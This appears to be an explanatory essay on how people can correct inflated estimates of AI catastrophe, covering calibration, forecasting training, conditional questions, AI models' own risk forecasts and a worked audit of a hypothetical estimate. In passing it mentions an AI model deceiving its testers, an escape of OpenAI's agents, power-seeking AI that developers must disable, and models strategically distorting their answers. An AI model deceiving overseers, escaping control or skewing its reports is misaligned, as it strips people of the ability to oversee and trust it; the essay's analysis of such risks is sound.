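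An adjustment can also count the same consideration twice. If someone gives the encounters class a heavy weight because AI may become more intelligent than people, they can't raise the result again for the same reason, since the class already includes it. The adjustment should use only what separates AI from the other cases. For example, humans get to design AI, which is a reason to go lower than the gorillas' experience suggests.

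Used carefully, the method can show how much of an estimate the evidence leaves unexplained. Someone whose p(doom) is 20% and who accepts the invented base rate of 2.8% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 9 to get from the base rate to their estimate. They can list what they have learned about AI, counting each finding once however many articles reported it. If those findings have a combined likelihood ratio of only 3, they raise the probability to about 8%, and the other 12 points may be inflation.

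They may also have been thinking of AI as a new species all along. Starting from 18.5%, they would need a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 to reach 20%, so the starting figure would account for almost all of their estimate. In that case, their reasons for giving the encounters so much weight deserve scrutiny, including whether they did so because the comparison is apt or because they have heard it so often.

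## Can calibration and other forecasting habits correct it?

People who start from a base rate still have to adjust it by judgment, and forecasters test their judgment by comparing their forecasts with what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If they give 10% to each of 200 events and only 5 happen, their forecasts were too high, and next time they should say something nearer 3%. An inflated p(doom) needs the same kind of correction.

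Forecasting accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Calibration alone doesn't make someone a good forecaster. Suppose 20 of 200 events happened. A person who gave every event a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. Another person gave a 40% chance to 40 of the events, of which 16 happened, and 2.5% to the other 160, of which 4 happened. This person is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.068, because they could tell which events were more likely.

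The Brier score barely changes with the kind of error that matters for p(doom). Saying 10% when the true chance is 1% adds only 0.0081 to the expected score on that question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) collected 568 Metaculus questions, on which the crowd's score averaged 0.084. A few errors of that size would be hard to notice among the ordinary misses.

### What an hour of training did

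The Good Judgment Project was a research team that tested whether people can learn to forecast better. It competed in four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, mostly on political and economic questions. Mellers and colleagues (2014) used random assignment to test how its forecasters were affected by training, teamwork, and "tracking", which meant grouping the best performers together. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that training lasting under an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. For someone who averages 0.20, that means a score of 0.18 or 0.19.

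Some forecasters learned probabilistic reasoning, while others learned to build scenarios by exploring assumptions, identifying what drives events, and considering best and worst cases. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls the result a rare exception, because there is little evidence that teaching people to overcome their biases improves their decisions.

Better scores don't necessarily mean less bias, though. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used the tournament data to separate errors that consistently go one way (bias) from random scatter (noise). The project had introduced all three methods to reduce bias. Satopää, quoted on the blog Commoncog, said that all three had reduced noise but only teamwork seemed to have reduced bias. According to a summary in Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, training reduced noise slightly and teamwork reduced it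 a lot.

This limitation is serious because inflation is a bias. Five colleagues whose evidence supports 5% might instead say 4%, 8%, 12%, 16% and 20%. If training only reduces noise, they might then say 10%, 11%, 12%, 13% and 14%. Their average would still be 12%, and their closer agreement could make it look more trustworthy. Training should do more for someone like Carlsmith, whose estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Teamwork is more promising, but members of the mixed teams in the extinction tournament hardly changed each other's minds.

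Skill at political forecasting may not carry over to AI. The superforecasters, who had forecast geopolitics well, underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, though the comparison covers only a handful of questions. Chang and colleagues left for later research the question of which parts of the training help with which kinds of problem.

Rare events are harder still, since a forecaster would need thousands of questions to learn whether their one-in-a-thousand forecasts are right. Morris describes plans to test skilled forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true answers, and to check whether their judgments of tiny probabilities contradict each other. A commenter on that post suggested showing people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 12% to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity and 10% to AI killing everyone is implying that such a catastrophe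 would have a five-in-six chance of leaving no survivors.

Another commenter suspected that people who estimate extinction are picturing the loss of 99% to 99.99% of humanity. Even a 99.99% loss would leave about 800,000 people alive, far more than the 5,000 in the tournament's definition of extinction. Someone who notices they were picturing such a loss may want to lower their estimate of extinction but not of catastrophe.

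### How much a quiet year can teach

Humanity's survival to 2036 would favour a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 10% by a ratio of only 1.1. If the two gave the same forecasts for each of a series of independent disasters, an observer who trusted both equally would favour the first by 20 to 1 after *n* disasters had failed to happen, where

1.1ⁿ = 20, so n = ln 20 / ln 1.1 ≈ 31.4

It therefore takes 32 questions on which nothing happens. Lower probabilities need many more.

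| Forecasts compared | Likelihood ratio per quiet question | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% and 30% | 1.39 | 10 |
| 1% and 10% | 1.10 | 32 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 1.009 | About 330 |

A single disaster would favour the 10% forecaster over the 1% forecaster by 10 to 1, cancelling out about 24 questions that resolved without a disaster. At one question a year, the comparison would take at least 32 years.

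The questions also have to be independent, and most questions about AI depend on the same few trends. As a rough guide, the formula for overlapping warnings implies that if the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of questions would provide no more evidence than 10 independent ones. If none of those 10 events happened, the results would favour an estimate of 1% over one of 10% by 2.6 to 1. Extinction itself is a single question, and forecasters get no score on it.

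### Earlier questions that would change someone's mind

People can instead look for smaller or earlier events that would shift their estimate. The tournament's organisers found that questions don't help with this if worried and sceptical people expect the same answer. Morris wants opponents to show that they understand each other's arguments, then agree in advance which results would change their minds.

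In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their view of extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

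A question scores well only if the event is both reasonably likely and informative. Suppose someone's estimate is 1%. Event A has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 5%, while event B has a 0.1% chance and would raise it to 50%. Including the small drop if the event doesn't happen, A should change the estimate by 0.8 percentage points on average and B by only 0.1, so A is the better question even though B is more dramatic.

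The interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The table shows the five best interview questions and the best of the popular ones.

| Question | Score (percentage of the maximum) |
| --- | --- |
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of assets, votes, movement or other basic access | 3.55% |
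| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, at a cost of over $5 million | 1.59% |
| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
| Best popular question: "superalignment" succeeds | 0.28% |

Even the best question gets only about 6% of the way to the maximum, so no single answer is likely to settle much. The precise wording is still useful. Someone who had written down the fourth question in 2024 would have to check what it cost to disable OpenAI's agents before deciding whether their escape counts.

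The scores come from only eight people, who had to make quick judgments about very small probabilities. They also measure how people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how they react when the event happens. McCaslin and colleagues want to check this when the questions start to resolve in 2030. Experts and superforecasters may also need different questions, since superforecasters were more interested in whether AI had done concrete harm than in whether anyone had successfully aligned an AI.

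### Asking AI models instead

AI models can answer thousands of forecasting questions without fatigue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO (Automated AI Risk Outlook), a dashboard that combines forecasts from leading models. At launch, it used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The models estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, with AI as the proximate cause. The table shows their median on 10 September 2026 alongside the answers the institute's human experts gave to a similar question that May and June.

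| Deadline | AI models | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). According to the institute's AIRO project page, the models update their forecasts weekly, and each does its own web searches and lists its main sources. When each model assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than it expected, its forecast of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

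AI models have become good forecasters. The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that, by July 2026, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. The comparison used human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that those forecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, which isn't how superforecasters normally work.

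A more relevant objection is that some models may rely on other people's forecasts. ForecastBench gives them the current prediction-market price for some questions, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's answers correlated with those prices at 0.994. *The copier line* (Dominus, August 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price they were given. Copying a good market price is sensible, but for AI catastrophe the most obvious numbers to copy are published estimates of p(doom).

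### Do the models inherit the bias?

Language models do seem to absorb the discussion of AI risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 models the AI Impacts survey's question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, without web search. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human AI researchers. At least 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect both what people have written and how developers trained the models to behave.

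If worried people write most of the text about AI risk, a model that averages this text will lean high even if nobody repeats a claim to it. That could explain why AIRO's forecasts are above the human experts'. But the forecasts may also reflect something the experts missed. In Kauk's data, more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Simple copying wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. Kauk suggests testing whether the models' estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

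Consulting several models adds little because they tend to make the same errors. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from different companies on the 568 Metaculus questions. By the formula for overlapping warnings, the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro puts it at 1.3). All three also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes". Before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus crowd had tended to overestimate the same kinds of events, which suggests that the models learned the habit from people, but this evidence is weak because the comparison used only five categories of question.

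The wording of a question may also bias the estimate. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. For 14 of them, the two answers added up to more than 100%, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimism. But a model that overrated success and underrated failure by the same amount would still total 100%, so the test seems to measure a tendency to give too much probability to whatever the question names. That tendency would push p(doom) up when someone asks about doom and down when they ask about survival.

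In that study, Claude Opus 4.6's answers added up to less than 100% and GPT-5.4's to more. This fits AIRO, where a later Opus model gave the lowest forecast and a later GPT model the highest, though four models are too few to establish a pattern. Comparisons of models before and after the final stages of training suggest that a developer's choices in those stages determine whether its models' estimates are too high or too low. A warning about optimism removed only about a third of GPT-5.4's excess over 100%.

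*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) uses the term "epistemic circularity" for the general problem that the systems estimating the risk are built like the ones that pose it. A very capable model might also distort its answers strategically. The paper recommends validation and human oversight rather than excluding such estimates. For now, a person who has read the expert surveys shouldn't treat AIRO's 6% estimate as fully independent of them. The weekly changes in that estimate may be more useful, and so may AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, which people will be able to check against outcomes.

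### Habits for one person

Considering the opposite has experimental support. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Participants who were told to be fair and unbiased still favoured the studies that supported their view and became more extreme. This polarisation disappeared among those who were asked how they would have judged the same study if it had found the reverse.

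Someone who reads that an AI model deceived its testers can ask whether they would have lowered their estimate of the risk if the model had been honest. If not, they should be wary of treating the deception as strong evidence. A sceptic who finds an honest model reassuring can likewise ask whether deception would have worried them.

Judging whether a claim is true when first hearing it also helps. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) cites a study by Pennycook and colleagues in which reminding people to consider whether information was true improved their judgments of its accuracy. Nobody can look up whether a forecast of extinction is true, so a person could instead note its source and main argument. When they hear the claim again, they can check whether anything is new.

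Warnings about repetition help only partly. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that social media platforms could count how often a user has seen similar messages and offer to show fewer of them. I expect this to work better than a warning because people wouldn't have to undo an effect they can't feel, but nobody seems to have tested it on p(doom). Users who see fewer repeats could also miss real news.

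Skilled forecasters sometimes resist dramatic news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung to imply that the US central bank would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. The company chose this example, and the same restraint would be a mistake when the news is informative, as news about AI progress was.

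### Two numbers and a review date

People can also separate their own impression from the estimate they reach after taking other people's judgment into account. Their own impression is the estimate they would give if they ignored the mere fact that other people hold a view. The other estimate is usually the better guide to action, but sharing only that one causes problems.

Suppose Anna's own impression is that AI catastrophe has a 4% chance, but she says 10% because Ben, who studies AI, says 20%. If she tells Carl only "10%", and Carl has also heard from Ben, he will count Ben's opinion twice. If she gives him both of her numbers, he can use her 4% and count Ben once. People can't perfectly separate their own impressions from what they've heard, but asking for both numbers would at least show how much of a group's agreement comes from deference.

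Setting a review date guards against a different mistake, always finding a reason to stay worried. Valentine compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to keep rising. The proposal to reconsider in January 2028 would have people commit to reassessing their worry before they have a failed prediction to explain away. Valentine also foresaw that if the scenario in "AI 2027" doesn't come true, people could excuse the failure by saying the warning prevented it.

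The first person to reply objected that most people with fairly short timelines expected the crucial period to be around 2032 to 2037, and that few expected anything terrible by 2028. If so, reaching 2028 without a catastrophe should change their estimates very little. For example, if someone's p(doom) is 30% and a fifth of that risk falls before 2028, surviving until then should lower it only to about 26%.

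But forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, so January 2028 is now a fair date to test their view of AI progress, though not whether such AI would be deadly. A useful review date therefore depends on the prediction, and the person making it should record in advance how much each result would change their estimate.

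### Auditing a 30% estimate

A hypothetical engineer puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI by 2100 at 30%. She remembers starting at 5% and lists what moved her: five warnings from people she respects, two reassurances from engineers at AI companies, and the escape of OpenAI's agents. She gives each warning a likelihood ratio of 1.5, each reassurance 0.8, and the escape 1.7. Together they multiply her odds by 8.3, which raises her estimate from 5% to 30%. All the numbers here and in the table are invented. The table shows how each step of an audit might change her estimate.

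| Step | Estimate afterwards | Possible direction | What the change rests on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge claims that share a source | 14% | Down for warnings, up for reassurances | Evidence about where each claim came from |
| Restate the number as odds | 14%, or about 1 in 7 | Either | No new evidence |
| Write the opposing case | 16% | Either | Facts she had left out, and her judgment of their weight |
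| Start from a reference-class estimate | 23% | Either | Counts of past cases, and a choice of weights |
| List near-term predictions | 23% for now | Either, later on | Results as they come in |

She first asks each person where their view came from. The five warnings rest on two reports, so she counts them as two, which lowers her estimate to 11%. The two reassurances came from the same company briefing, and counting them once raises her estimate to 14%. This removes double counting, but it would be wrong to merge people who had checked the same argument independently.

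Next she writes 14% as "1 in 7", slightly less than the chance of rolling a six on a die. If that seems absurdly high, she may have been using percentages to express worry rather than probability, as many people in the tournament's public survey probably did. She decides that 1 in 7 is what she means. If she had lowered the number only because the new format felt different, she would have had no evidence for the change.

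For the opposing case, she writes down why the risk might be much lower than she thinks. She had never counted OpenAI's pause after the escape, which suggests that companies respond to warnings, and she gives it a ratio of 0.8. She then argues that her new number is too low, citing METR's finding that AI is already speeding up AI research, which she gives a ratio of 1.5. Together, the two ratios raise her estimate to 16%. Someone else could list the same facts and reach a lower estimate.

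She now notices that she can't justify her starting estimate of 5%, which was just a number that people around her used. She replaces it with 7.5%, the invented reference-class estimate that gives encounters with more capable species a weight of 10%, and applies the same evidence. This raises her final estimate to 23%. It would have been 10% if she had left out the encounters and 45% if she had weighted all three classes equally. Her choice of past cases therefore matters more than any other step, and repetition may have influenced that choice too.

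Finally, she lists events that could happen by the end of 2027. She gives a 40% chance that another AI agent escapes and seriously damages an outside organisation, which she thinks would raise her estimate to 32%. Since her possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 23%, she should drop to 17% if it doesn't happen. If she would drop only to 21%, another escape should raise her estimate no higher than 26%.
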